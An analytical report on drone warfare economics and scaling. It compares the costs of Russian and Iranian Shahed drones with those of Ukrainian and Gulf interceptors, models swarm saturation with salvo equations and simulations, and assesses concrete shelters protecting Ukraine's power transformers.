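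Decoys make the ratio worse for the defender. If a third of the drones in a mass attack are decoys, as in early 2026, and the decoys cost nothing, the average drone costs $23,300. The upper end of Ukraine's worst-case interceptor ratio would then be 0.9, close to even. Decoys do cost something, so the true ratio is a little better for the defender.

### Jet-powered drones

Jet-powered drones cost more to build and to stop. Ruslan Trad puts the price of one at $50,000 to $70,000, up to twice the usual Shahed price. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) cites estimates that the new models cost several times as much as the old ones, which would put them above $100,000.

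The cost depends on the weapon. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, gives a range of $2,000 to $4 million per interception. In an example from Dilo with assumed numbers, a unit uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to shoot down 100 jets and spends another $400,000 on detection, standby duty and upkeep, which comes to $24,000 per kill. Using the same number of small missiles at $20,000 each raises the cost to $44,000 per kill. But if one missile can replace three interceptors, missiles cost less per kill.

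Both results are below the price of a $60,000 jet drone, but a few expensive shootdowns can erase that advantage. If interceptors bring down nine jet drones at $24,000 each and a fighter shoots down the tenth with an AIM-9X, the average rises to about $70,000, not counting the fighter's flying time. Zelensky said in late August 2026 that combat aircraft were then the main protection against jet drones, so Ukraine was probably paying much more than Dilo's example suggests.

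Russia also pays for the drones that don't get through, so its cost for each one that does is the price of a drone divided by the share that get through. CSIS used this method to estimate that Russia spent about $350,000 per target struck with Shaheds in 2022–2024, when about one in ten hit, compared with around $1 million for its most cost-effective missile.

According to General Staff figures in Dilo, Ukraine stopped 89 percent of ordinary Shaheds and 66 percent of jet-powered ones in October 2026. If an ordinary Shahed costs $35,000 and a jet-powered one $60,000, Russia spent $318,000 for each ordinary Shahed that got through and $176,000 for each jet-powered one. But if Meduza's estimates are right and the jet-powered model costs $105,000, three times as much as an ordinary Shahed, Russia spent $309,000 for each one that got through and saved almost nothing by switching.

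Presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov estimates that ordinary Shaheds stop making sense for Russia once Ukraine intercepts more than 70 to 80 percent of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* (2026). CSIS's figures suggest the threshold is higher. With 90 percent intercepted, a Shahed still cost Russia only a third as much per target as its best missile, although the missile's warhead was about 20 times as heavy. Russia had also kept using Shaheds for years while Ukraine stopped more than 80 percent of them.

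### A year of protection

Cost per kill leaves out most of what a defender needs before it can fire. CSIS lists trained operators, sensors, software that combines the sensor data, and communications that survive jamming. An interceptor commander known as Phoenix told Military Times, "We just need better radar." In 2023–2024 a Ukrainian charity spent 330 million hryvnias, about $7 million, on communications and mobile command posts for air defense.

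Dilo estimates that a defense system for one large industrial site costs $250,000 to $500,000 or more. Staff cost extra. Keeping three people on duty at all hours takes about 13 employees if each works 40 hours a week.

The interceptor's price has little effect on the cost per kill at a site that shoots down few drones. Suppose equipment, crews and upkeep cost $400,000 a year for one site, and each kill costs another $8,300. If the site shoots down 100 drones in a year, the full cost is $12,300 per drone. If it shoots down ten, the cost is $48,300 each, which is more than the price of a Shahed. If it shoots down only one, the cost is $408,300.

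A country has to protect many sites that may never be attacked, because it doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose. At Dilo's prices, equipment for 1,000 large sites would cost $250 million to $500 million, even if drones attacked only 20 of them. Mobile crews and shared radars reduce the cost, but only where sites are close enough for one crew to reach several.

Dilo also modeled a year of defense for Ukraine. It assumed that Russia keeps launching Shahed-type drones at the October rate, about 78,000 a year, and that Ukraine uses two munitions per kill and pays another 20 to 30 percent for detection, staff and upkeep. Stopping about 58,000 drones and 600 missiles would cost $4.3 billion to $5.1 billion. About $2 billion of that would go to munitions against ballistic missiles, leaving $2.3 billion to $3.1 billion for the drones and the remaining missiles.

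Russia would pay about $2.7 billion for 78,000 Shaheds at $35,000 each, or $3.7 billion if half were jets at $60,000 each. So the two sides would spend similar amounts on the drone war, even though an interceptor costs a small fraction of what a Shahed does. The model leaves out new air-defense batteries, aircraft and shelters, so Ukraine would actually spend more. Russia may also spend more. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's claim that Russian internal documents show $12 billion planned for jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

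### What a hit costs

A defender buys protection to avoid damage, so the damage belongs in the calculation. Another layer of defense is worth paying for if

(fall in the chance of a hit) × (damage from a hit) > cost of the layer per attack.

In Dilo's example, a hit does $2 million of damage and the extra layer cuts the chance of a hit from 20 to 15 percent. Expected damage per attack falls from $400,000 to $300,000, so the layer pays for itself if it costs less than $100,000 per attack. This calculation doesn't include the attacker's costs.

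Even a Patriot missile can be worth firing at a drone. The Ukrainian retailer EVA lost a distribution center near Kyiv and estimated the damage to the building alone at about 1 billion hryvnias, roughly $22 million. A $3.8 million missile that is certain to hit would be worth firing if the drone had more than about a one-in-six chance of destroying a building like that.

The stronger objection to shooting down a cheap drone with a Patriot is that Ukraine may have none left for the next ballistic missile. On November 7, 2026, Ukraine shot down only four of 36 ballistic missiles, and Zelensky blamed a shortage of Patriot interceptors. The United States has approved the possible sale of 500 more to Ukraine for an estimated $2.1 billion, but deliveries may not begin until the last quarter of 2030.

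Air-raid alerts cost Ukraine money even when its defenses stop every drone. Its economy minister, Oleksandr Kravchenko, said the economy loses $45 million for each hour that businesses stop during alerts, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026). Russia could buy almost 1,300 Shaheds for that amount. The figure looks high, since Ukraine's economy produces roughly $200 billion a year, or about $23 million an hour averaged over day and night. It could be right only for a nationwide stoppage in working hours. But even a tenth of that hourly loss would buy more than 100 Shaheds. Better interceptors would prevent the loss only if people felt safe enough to keep working through an alert.

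### The United Arab Emirates

Iran attacked the Gulf states after the United States and Israel began bombing it on February 28, 2026. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) took about half of the strikes. Its defenses were expensive and designed mainly to stop ballistic missiles.

Semafor reported that Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated in the first days of Iran's attacks that the UAE spent $20 to $28 shooting down drones for every dollar Iran spent on them. Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* gives the calculation, in which Iran launched 541 Shaheds costing $20,000 to $50,000 each and the UAE stopped 506 of them at an assumed cost of $500,000 to $1.5 million each.

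| | Ukraine, February 2026 (interceptor drones only) | UAE, first days of the Iran war |
|---|---|---|
| Drones stopped | over 1,500 | 506 |
| Attacker's spending | about $53 million, at $35,000 each | $11–27 million |
| Defender's spending | at most $19–32 million | $253–759 million |
| Cost-exchange ratio | at most 0.4–0.6 | 20–28 |

The comparison is uneven because the Ukrainian column leaves out the two-thirds of kills made by guns, jamming, aircraft and missiles. Nobody has published what those kills cost.

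Grieco's result depends on which weapons the UAE used, and the accounts differ. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that Gulf states generally kept their best interceptors for other targets and used helicopters, aircraft and short-range defenses against drones. But a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima says they also fired Patriots at Shaheds. A Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times says they fired Patriots at drones only when everything else had failed, and relied mainly on fighters, which tried to use their guns first.

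An F-16 that spends an hour in the air and shoots down one Shahed with its gun costs about $25,000, roughly as much as the drone. If it uses an AIM-9X missile, the kill costs $510,000. *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* (Fainberg and Fadlon, 2026) gives the UAE's count of 2,256 drones intercepted before the ceasefire of April 8. At these rates, shooting them all down would cost about $56 million with guns alone and $1.15 billion with missiles alone, so Grieco's estimate holds only if missiles made most of the kills. The F-16's gun has ammunition for about five seconds of firing, and rounds that miss can fall on people below, so pilots over a city often had good reason to use a missile.

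In March 2026 the United States said it had sent 10,000 Ukrainian-developed interceptor drones to the Middle East. At $3,000 to $5,000 each, they would have cost $30 million to $50 million, far less than even Grieco's low estimate for the first days.

The damage was far larger than either side's spending on drones. *US-Iran war has caused over $200 billion in damage in the Gulf* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports the insurer Allianz Trade's estimate of physical damage across the region, where more than 80 energy facilities were hit. *Middle East energy repair bill may hit $58b* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports an earlier estimate by the consultancy Rystad, which covers only energy and heavy industry and includes up to $19 billion in Iran. Neither estimate separates drone damage from missile damage. If drones did only 5 percent of the damage Allianz Trade counted, that would be $10 billion, so an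 expensive defense that stopped over 95 percent of them, as the UAE reports, was probably worth the money.

The supply of interceptors may have worried Gulf governments more than the cost. WHMI cites estimates by the American think tank JINSA that Bahrain had used up to 87 percent of its Patriot missiles, and the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent. Lockheed Martin built 620 of the newest type in the previous year. By contrast, an industry representative said in March that Ukrainian industry could make two to three times as many interceptor drones as Ukraine's forces needed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026).

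Tom Karako of CSIS thinks analysts focus too narrowly on the cost imbalance and that what each side can afford matters more. A rich country can, for a while, pay 20 times what its attacker does. JINSA's *Burn Rate* applied a similar test to the June 2025 war, in which Iran fired ballistic missiles costing $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion and Israel and the United States spent about $1.5 billion on interceptors. It concluded that the war had probably cost Iran more, especially relative to its income.

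Karako also said that destroying Iran's drones and launchers would matter more than the choice of interceptor. The Gulf Research Center estimates that a precision-guided bomb costs $25,000 to $100,000. One bomb that destroyed 50 stored Shaheds would cost at most $2,000 per drone, less than most interceptors, though the aircraft would have to find and reach the store first.

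## Do larger swarms favor the attacker or the defender?

If both sides add drones in the same proportion, more attackers usually get through, so larger swarms favor the attacker at first. They start to favor the defender only if interceptors can cover every path to the target, and no army is known to have done that against a large attack.

### One salvo against one target

An equation from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress shows why the attacker gains first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, apply it to missiles fired at a warship, and the same arithmetic works for drones. All the attackers arrive in one salvo, and the defender divides its interceptors evenly among them:

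expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attackers and D the number of interceptors, so there are D/A interceptors per attacker. P is the chance that one interceptor destroys the attacker it is sent at. Q is the chance that an attacker hits the target if no interceptor destroys it. An attacker survives only if every interceptor sent at it misses, which has probability (1 − P)^(D/A).

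Suppose each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping its target (P = 0.7), every attacker that gets through hits (Q = 1), and the defender sends two interceptors at each attacker. On average, 9% of the attackers survive (0.3 × 0.3), so ten attackers score 0.9 hits and 1,000 score 90. The target therefore takes a hundred times as many hits when both sides have a hundred times as many weapons.

The defender can hold the number of hits steady only by adding interceptors faster than the attacker adds drones.

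| Attackers | Hits with two interceptors each | Interceptors per attacker to hold hits to 0.9 | Total interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 9 | 3.9 | about 390 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 5.8 | about 5,800 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 7.7 | about 77,000 |

Each tenfold increase in attackers adds about 1.9 interceptors per attacker. The defender may still be able to afford this, since 5.8 of Ukraine's interceptor drones cost less than one Shahed. The equation is exact only when D/A is a whole number, since a crew cannot send 5.8 interceptors at a drone. Sending six at 900 of the attackers and five at the other 100 also gives 0.9 expected hits, and uses an average of 5.9 interceptors per attacker.

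The defender needs fewer interceptors if each one is more likely to succeed. Against 1,000 attackers, the defender needs 7.7 interceptors per attacker if P is 0.6, the success rate President Zelensky gave for Ukraine's interceptor drones, and 3 per attacker if P is 0.9. But the equation assumes that misses are independent, which they aren't if fog blinds every interceptor.

The equation also assumes that the defender fires everything at once. A defender with more time can fire one interceptor, see whether it hit, and fire another only if it missed. Making up to six attempts per attacker this way stops as many attackers as firing six at each, but uses only about 1.4 interceptors per attacker on average. Against 1,000 attackers, that is about 1,400 interceptors instead of 6,000. A crew has time for about seven complete engagements against a propeller-driven Shahed, but only one against the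 fastest jet-powered Geran. Against jets it has to fire everything at once, which uses far more interceptors.

### Saturation

The equation doesn't limit how many interceptors a defender can fire in the time available. In practice, launchers, radars and crews do, and an attack that exceeds their limit saturates the defense.

Suppose a site has ten launchers, each with time for seven engagements against propeller-driven Shaheds. At 70 percent success, those 70 engagements destroy 49 drones on average. An attack of 40 Shaheds would almost always fail completely, while an attack of 100 would get about 51 through and an attack of 200 about 151. Once the defense has used all its engagements, every additional drone gets through, and spare interceptors don't help because the launchers have no time to fire them. Against the fastest jets, the same ten launchers get only ten engagements and destroy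 about seven.

Attackers can also choose where to strike. Suppose a defender has 2,000 interceptors, 200 at each of ten sites, and none can reach another site. If 1,000 drones spread out evenly, each meets two interceptors and 90 get through. If all 1,000 attack one site, its 200 interceptors destroy about 140 and 860 get through. This wastes many of the drones, since far fewer than 860 would wreck most sites. Concentrating the attack matters most when one site is worth much more than the others. Interceptors that can cover several sites reduce the attacker's advantage.

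Several waves are harder to defend against than one if the defender doesn't know how many are coming. With 2,000 interceptors against two waves of 500, a defender that sends two at each attacker lets 90 through in total. A defender that expects only one wave might send four at each attacker. It then lets only four through in the first wave, but it has no interceptors left for the second, and all 500 attackers in that wave get through. But waves can help a defender that has time to reload between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds of attack would not usually change how the balance between attacker and defender shifts with scale, though they had not studied this in depth.

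Reusable interceptors would help the defender most. If each of the 2,000 interceptors could survive to make three attempts, the defender would have six attempts per attacker, and the expected hits from 1,000 attackers would fall from 90 to fewer than one. Guns can already make repeated attempts until they run out of ammunition. Most interceptor drones cannot, and even those that can return do so only if they found no target.

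### When growth starts to help the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the pattern in which growth first favors the attacker and then the defender "offensive-then-defensive scaling". They explain it with a ground invasion in which an army attacks a front with ten points where it could break through. To break through at a point, it needs twice the defender's strength there. At most one unit of force can fit at each point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly.

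Their formula gives these results when both sides have the same total force:

| Units on each side | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

If each side has one unit and the defender spreads its unit evenly over ten points, it has only a tenth of a unit at each, and the attacker breaks through wherever it concentrates. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker would need more than one unit at a single point to beat that, but only one unit fits, so it can't break through anywhere.

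They list four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern:

- If the defender covers one path as heavily as possible, almost nothing gets through on that path.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every path that heavily.
- At some lower level of investment, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails on every path, and does real damage if it succeeds on at least one.

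The second condition, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call "defensive saturation", is harder to meet. It is the reverse of an attacker saturating a defense. They doubt that missile defense can meet it. A ship with unlimited interceptors would still have to keep them from colliding with or destroying one another, and a real ship can store and launch only a limited number. If the condition isn't met, adding missiles on both sides leads to more hits, as in the salvo equation.

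Defensive drones might do better because they can coordinate their movements, hover in a fixed area and engage several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that it is "plausible but far from certain" that growing swarms will eventually favor the defender. Their argument covers drones defending against drones, and they note that the argument matters less if defenders rely mainly on guns or weapons that affect a whole area.

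A defender could conceivably fill the air around one valuable site with interceptors, but not the air over every city in a country, at least with today's interceptors. As a rough estimate, if each hovering interceptor can guard a circle with a radius of 100 meters, covering a dome with a radius of 1 km around a power station takes at least 200 interceptors. A dome with a radius of 10 km, closer to the size of a city, takes at least 20,000. Both figures assume that only one attacker comes through each circle. The defender would also need several times as many drones to keep that number in the air while others recharge.

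### What simulations add

Simulations can include details that the equations leave out, such as defenders that survive destroying an attacker. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a battle between two swarms. The attackers fly toward a target and steer around the defenders, while the defenders launch from the target and head for the middle of the attacking swarm. Each drone shoots at the nearest enemy and is more likely to destroy it at shorter range. In one run, 40 attackers destroyed the target and all 40 defenders, even though both sides had identical weapons, because only the attackers dodged.

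Clark and colleagues varied the number of drones, their rate of fire and their weapon range, and found that a single quantity, the effective number of attackers, largely determined the outcome:

effective attackers ≈ 5 × e^(−1.8 × Rd/Ra) × A × (Fa/Fd)^0.6

Clark and colleagues estimate that the defenders win when they have about twice as many drones as there are effective attackers. Their formula takes into account each side's weapon range and rate of fire, and it works when the defenders' range is at least about 60 percent of the attackers'. With equal weapons, 50 attackers count as 41, so the defenders need about 83 drones. If the defenders' drones fire twice as fast but have only two-thirds of the attackers' range, they need about 99.

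The two-to-one rule is rough. The curve Clark and colleagues fitted to their results has about a fifth of the attackers surviving at that ratio, so a defender that can't let any through should plan for a higher one.

Defenders with very short-range weapons did much worse. Below a critical range, the effective size of the attacking swarm rose by a factor of 10 to 100 according to one passage and 100 to 1,000 according to another. Even at the low end, a defender would need ten times as many drones to compensate. Clark and colleagues think the critical range depends on how far the attackers stay from the defenders, but they did not vary that distance. This disadvantage might matter for interceptors that have to collide with their target. But the simulated attackers also shoot at the defenders, whereas a Shahed normally just flies to its target.

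They also simulated defenders chasing attackers that scatter and don't shoot back, and in that case the defenders benefited from scale. The table compares these results with the salvo equation, at a kill chance of 0.7 and expected hits held to 0.9.

| Model | Defenders can survive a kill | Attackers shoot back | Increase in defenders needed for eight times as many attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvo equation, 10 to 80 attackers | no | no | about 15 times |
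| Battle between swarms | yes | yes | 8 times |
| Chasing scattered attackers | yes | no | 4 times |
| Chasing with optimized flight paths | yes | no | 2 times |

The rows measure success differently, and Clark and colleagues call the optimized result preliminary and say their exponents are specific to their models. But the pattern fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that defenders able to engage one attacker after another gain the most from growth. An interceptor that destroys itself with its target can engage only one attacker, so only the first row applies to it.

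How the defender assigns its interceptors can matter as much as how many it has. In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Allen (2026) simulated 8 to 12 attackers against 10 to 16 single-use interceptors, with at least one interceptor for each attacker. The interceptors flew at 250 to 290 km/h, about as fast as Ukraine's earlier interceptors, and the attackers flew at 160 to 200 km/h, about as fast as the Shahed. A defense counted as successful only if it stopped every attacker.

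| Tactic against attackers that make evasive turns | Attackers stopped | Trials in which all were stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Each interceptor chases the nearest attacker | 80.2% | 14.6% |
| A central planner spreads interceptors over all attackers | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| Game theory, planning for an attacker that responds | 99.1% | 96.8% |

Most of the improvement came from making sure that a defender was chasing every attacker. Game theory added 2.2 percentage points against evasive attackers, but only 0.8 points against attackers that flew without evasive turns. It performed better in 500 paired trials, and Allen estimates a 99.9 percent probability that it is really better against evasive attackers.

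Allen's success rates would be much lower in a larger attack. If interceptors stop 99.1 percent of attackers and their failures are independent, they stop every attacker in a group of ten 91 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the time in a group of 100 and almost never in a group of 1,000. Attackers were also at a big disadvantage in these trials because they couldn't see the interceptors, while the defender knew every drone's position and had perfect communications. The simulation leaves out altitude and can count an interception from tens of meters away. Allen excluded attackers faster than the interceptors because the simplified physics would have made the results meaningless, so the figures can't be applied to Russia's jets.

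Sensor errors can weaken a defense far more than a better tactic strengthens it. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) simulated a defense that reassigns its drones as it detects new attackers. The defense stopped 99.9 percent of attackers with perfect sensors and 85.6 percent with sensors that could miss drones or misjudge their position. Out of 1,000 attackers, one would get through in the first case and 144 in the second. The simulated defenders were also faster than the attackers, so a real defense could stop fewer.

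Unlike these simulations, *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose among many places in a city. It models the attack as a game and tests it on street maps of 80 cities. In the standard setup, four attacking drones, each able to strike four times, face four defending drones. The defender decides how likely it is to guard each neighborhood, then places its drones at random according to those odds. The attacker knows the odds but not where the drones are, and chooses its best response. The defender can't locate an attacking drone until its first strike, so it can prevent only the later strikes unless a defending drone happens to be in the right place.

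The randomness matters because an attacker could avoid a fixed defense. Mutzari and colleagues' method did better for the defender than a simpler rule that assigned drones in proportion to the value of each neighborhood's best targets, but it still left most of the city uncovered. The method divides a city into eight neighborhoods per defending drone, so four drones share 32 neighborhoods and the average neighborhood has a one-in-eight chance of being guarded.

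If the number of neighborhoods stays at 32 while both sides grow, the city shows offensive-then-defensive scaling, meaning that growth favors the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose the defender guards every neighborhood with equal probability and each attacker goes to a different one. With four drones on each side, an average of 3.5 attackers meet no defender. That average rises to 6 with eight drones on each side and 8 with 16, then falls to 6 with 24 and to zero with 32. Even then, the attacker could send two drones to the same neighborhood, so the defender would need spare drones.

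### Have drones made attack dominant?

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones were used heavily. They concluded that drones had not shifted the advantage toward attackers, made weak armies the equals of strong ones, or eliminated close combat. They argue that air warfare is a contest between aircraft trying to hide and defenses trying to find them. Drones are vulnerable to air defenses and jamming, and need other forces to support them. Armies that are bad at hiding or finding suffer heavy losses, whether or not they have drones.

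Those wars involved far fewer drones than the war in Ukraine, and many were larger, remotely piloted aircraft meant to return after each mission, such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2. Ukraine is a useful test because it adds mass production, cheap one-way drones and software that can steer without a radio link.

The first large increase in Russian launches began in September 2024. Over six months, launches and hits both rose more than eightfold, as the salvo equation predicts when the defense grows as fast as the attack.

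But more launches did not always mean more hits. Russia launched fewer drones in November 2026 than in May, yet the share that got past the defense rose from 6.2 to 13.5 percent. In the equation, this rise fits either a drop from 2.3 interceptors per attacker to 1.7, with P still at 0.7, or a drop in P from 0.7 to 0.58, with Ukraine still using 2.3 interceptors. The second is more likely, since Russia had switched to jets in the meantime. Over those months, the quality of the weapons mattered more than the number of drones Russia launched.

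The largest attacks in the models have not occurred in the war in Ukraine. Even in May 2026, Russia launched an average of only about 260 drones a day across the whole country, many of them decoys. Analysts have imagined millions of drones attacking a group of warships. A defense that copes with hundreds of drones spread across a country could still fail against thousands at one site.

Whether Calcara and colleagues are right also depends on the attacker's goal. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that an offense-defense balance exists only for a particular goal, form of conflict and set of opponents. Treating all attacks alike hides the difference between taking territory and hitting buildings.

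In fights over territory, the war in Ukraine mostly supports the view that drones favor the defender. Troops and vehicles have to move to attack, and drones make movement dangerous. In Kursk, for example, fiber-optic drones helped Russia undo a Ukrainian advance.

The case is weaker for long-range strikes. Several hundred drones get past Ukraine's defenses every month, and Russia can keep attacking without gaining ground. Ukraine's Spiderweb attack on Russian airfields relied on secrecy, which fits the claim that hiding matters. But it also let the weaker side do a kind of damage that once required an air force.

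Calcara and colleagues emphasized that drones are vulnerable to jamming and air defense. Jamming has since lost much of its effect, while air defense has lost less.

Their claim about close combat also needs qualifying, because drones now carry out most strikes at the front and Ukraine says it has taken at least one position without infantry.

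## Can hardened sites withstand the drones that get through?

Hardening limits the damage from drones that get past the other defenses. A concrete wall works without anyone detecting the drone, so it still protects in fog, against drones without a radio link, and against drones that a radar crew mistook for birds. Many drones arriving at once can't overwhelm a wall the way they can overwhelm a gun crew, and apart from repairs, the wall costs the same however many arrive. But the wall has to be strong enough to withstand the warhead, repeated hits can wear it down, and some things are too big to enclose.

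Interception and hardening multiply each other's effect:

drones the attacker must launch = hits needed to destroy the target / share of drones that get through.

Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, told parliament in early 2026 that concrete shelters at power sites had in some cases withstood up to 20 drone hits, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. The table assumes that one hit destroys an unsheltered target, that 21 hits destroy a sheltered one, and that each drone costs $35,000.

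| Interception rate | Drones needed, no shelter | Drones needed, with shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 ($35,000) | 21 ($735,000) |
| 80% | 5 ($175,000) | 105 ($3.7 million) |
| 90% | 10 ($350,000) | 210 ($7.4 million) |
| 95% | 20 ($700,000) | 420 ($14.7 million) |

On these assumptions, a shelter with no air defense protects about as well as intercepting 95 percent of the drones. The real numbers could be better for the defender, because many drones that get through would miss the shelter, or worse, because the 20 hits Shmyhal mentioned may have landed on several shelters at one site.

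### Concrete around Ukraine's transformers

Russia began mass strikes on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022, mostly against high-voltage substations. The strikes caused the only full blackout in the country's history. Ukraine then defined three levels of protection, which Censor.NET describes in *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025).

| Level | Structure | Designed against | Status in October 2025 |
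|---|---|---|---|
| I | sandbags and gabions (filled wire cages) | flying fragments | in place at key equipment |
| II | concrete around a transformer | attack drones, missile fragments | 74 large transformers inside |
| III | large permanent structure | direct hits by individual missiles | none finished |

A substation can cover several dozen hectares, so engineers reserved Levels II and III for autotransformers, the large units that connect lines of different voltages and are hardest to replace.

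By mid-October 2025, Russia had destroyed one of the 74 transformers with a direct hit from a heavy missile. Oleksandr Kharchenko, director of the Energy Industry Research Center in Kyiv, called this 98 percent effectiveness, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025). He said one site took 13 hits in a single attack and kept working.

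The 98 percent includes every shelter, even those Russia may never have hit. Serhii Sukhomlyn, who heads the state Restoration Agency, said that autumn that shelters had withstood strikes at more than 14 substations. If only 15 sheltered transformers had been hit, one loss would mean that 93 percent survived, which is still a very good result. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of the state grid operator Ukrenergo, said protection had saved at least half of the objects from destruction during one series of attacks, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrenergo saves half of its substation equipment through passive protection*. His more modest claim may be more useful to anyone deciding whether to build shelters, because it leaves out equipment that would have survived anyway.

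In January 2026 Sukhomlyn said that strikes had not destroyed a single transformer at his agency's sites, even on days with up to 12 direct Shahed hits (NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations* (2026)). A parliamentary commission had already reported the loss of one transformer that the agency had sheltered. Both statements can be true if Sukhomlyn meant only drone strikes. The commission also found that Ukraine lost several transformers in the second half of 2024 where Level II shelters were unfinished. That suggests the shelters prevented losses, but a proper comparison would also need a count of unsheltered transformers that survived hits, which is not available.

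Most of this evidence comes from Shahed strikes. A jet-powered 850 kg Geran-5 flying at 600 km/h has almost 50 times the kinetic energy of a 200 kg Shahed at 180 km/h. The published results don't separate hits by jets from hits by propeller-driven drones.

### What the shelters cost

Ukrenergo paid up to 120 million hryvnias on average for a Level II shelter for one transformer, or about $2.9 million at the late-2025 exchange rate, while the Restoration Agency paid 200 million to 500 million ($5 million to $12 million). The commission concluded that the agency's prices were three to four times the market level, and its chairman asked for a criminal investigation. In recordings released by Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, people discuss whether to raise kickbacks on contracts for protective structures from 10 to 15 percent.

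Shmyhal argues that concrete is a better buy than interception because one shelter costs less than a Patriot missile, which he prices at about $3 million. Ukrenergo's shelters do cost less than that, but the agency's don't. The comparison is also misleading because Ukraine tries to keep its Patriots for ballistic missiles, and a Level II shelter isn't built to survive a direct hit from one.

Interceptor drones are a fairer comparison. At $8,300 per kill, the shelter's $2.9 million would pay for about 350 kills. But a site with its own interceptor crew also pays perhaps $400,000 a year for equipment, staff and upkeep, so the shelter would cost less after about seven years even if no drones came. However, the shelter protects only one transformer, while interceptors protect everything nearby.

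The Restoration Agency's 22 contracts for Level III, the protection against missiles, were worth 98.3 billion hryvnias, about five times the 19.3 billion for its 22 Level II contracts. International partners saw no point in paying for Level III until someone had tested it, and work at most sites stopped in the summer of 2024. In late 2025 Sukhomlyn said the structures were between 10 and 56 percent complete. The agency had spent at least 16 billion hryvnias ($380 million) on them in 2023 and 2025 alone. At Ukrenergo's price, that money would have bought about 130 Level II shelters, enough for most of the country's large transformers.

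The newest approach is to move substations underground. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* reports that by February 2026 Ukrenergo had put one in a concrete bunker and started on another, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars each. Burying all of Ukrenergo's nearly 100 key substations at $20 million each would cost about $2 billion. Aris (2026), in *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*, puts the cost of burying roughly 100 substations at only $100 million, which is hard to reconcile with the price of the first two. He also reports that Estonia began shielding its own grid with concrete in March 2026, after a drone hit a power plant.

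Concrete defenses are slow to build. The Restoration Agency needed two years to protect 46 units at 22 substations. State auditors found that its drone defenses were less than 75 percent ready at the end of 2024, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine's energy facilities is incomplete* (2025). By October 2026, builders had finished work on nearly 120 of 170 Ukrenergo sites, UA.News reported in *Ukraine has begun strengthening security at 170 Ukrenergo substations*.

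### What nobody can enclose

The 70 or so large transformers that Ukraine had in shelters by November 2025 were enough for nearly all of its electricity consumption, Kudrytskyi said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025). He said the country has 160 to 180 such transformers, which together can carry two or three times as much power as it uses. Seventy is about 40 percent of the total, enough for 0.8 to 1.2 times consumption if the units are of similar size, which is consistent with his claim. But the claim assumes that the sheltered transformers are where the grid needs them.

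Ukraine still went through severe power cuts that winter because Russia also attacked power plants, and sheltered transformers can't deliver power that plants aren't generating. Between October 2025 and early March 2026, Russia damaged more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, of which Ukraine had partially restored 3.5, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Ukraine has endured the most challenging winter in its history* (2026). By the end of winter the country was short of 5 to 6 gigawatts, more than a quarter of what it had in the autumn (Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light*).

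Enclosing an entire power plant isn't realistic. Sukhomlyn estimated that enclosing one large thermal plant would take about five years, cost tens of billions of hryvnias, and require a shell like the one over the Chornobyl reactor. Engineers can protect parts of a plant so that it keeps running at reduced output after a hit. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, concentrates on rebuilding quickly instead.

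An undamaged plant can also be unable to deliver its power. On February 7, 2026, Russia attacked substations connected to Ukraine's nuclear plants and cut nuclear output by about half, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's worst attack on substations halves Ukraine's nuclear power output*.

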